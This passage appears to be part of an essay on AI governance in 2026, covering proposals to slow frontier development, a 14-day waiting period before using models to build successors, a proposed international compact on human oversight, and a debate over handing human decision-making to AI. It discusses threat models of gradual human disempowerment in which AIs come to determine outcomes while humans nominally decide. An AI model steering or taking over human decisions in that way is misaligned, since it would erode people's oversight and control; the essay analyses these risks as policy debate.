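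That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, Axios reports. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Amodei still rejected a pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

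Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Reuters saw the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. The gap supports Hendrycks's view of competition, since even a company that wanted a longer wait chose a much shorter one. Yet Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, so it could still slow down somewhat despite competition.

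A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait would allow at most six. Hendrycks worries about generations that last minutes, so either wait would be a large change. In the earlier example, agents with weak constraints became a majority in the thirteenth round of copying. If each round needed a new generation of models, reaching that majority would take at least six months with the shorter wait and more than two years with the longer one. But the speed limit wouldn't stop companies from copying a rival's lax instructions, because they can do that without a new model.

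Amodei also argues that competition can encourage caution, which he calls a "race to the top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff thus selects for safer practices. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, so it is hard to judge how much the effect depends on a shortage of researchers. If AIs take over most research, companies will have less need to impress human researchers.

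A slower pace would give Kulveit and colleagues more time for the research they want. But none of Amodei's five elements concerns what happens to people's influence once safe AIs do most of the work.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, used language closer to theirs on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He said he feared that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. For people worried about gradual disempowerment, the compact's value would depend on whether routine approval of an AI's recommendations counts as oversight.

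### Whether to hand decisions over

Business leaders argued openly that November about handing control to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive less once the cars are safer than human drivers. Wang, by then Meta's top AI leader, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

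Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between AI governing people and AI doing more of their work and analysis. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) was unconvinced, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

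Whatever Amodei's real view, the 2025 paper gives a reason to doubt that his distinction will last. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The politicians are asking for work or analysis and still formally make the decisions, but the AIs may end up determining most of the result.

Mills notes that Amodei has also said people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. That would mean deliberately giving up some of AI's benefits to keep human influence, as the 2025 paper recommends. Like the paper's other limits, it would be a stopgap, because people would have to give up more of those benefits as AIs improved.

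The executives mostly argued about whether people should choose to hand over control, while Kulveit and colleagues fear a handover that nobody chooses. Ball's account of the industry is closer to that fear. In a lecture he later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he urged people to reject the belief that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry think this outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who didn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, but who saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and preferred it to extinction.

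Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, concludes that AI companies don't have a better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all. That would rule out the most extreme scenarios in both arguments, but perhaps not the others. Gradual disempowerment requires only AIs good enough to replace most workers and officials, which a ban on superintelligence might still allow.
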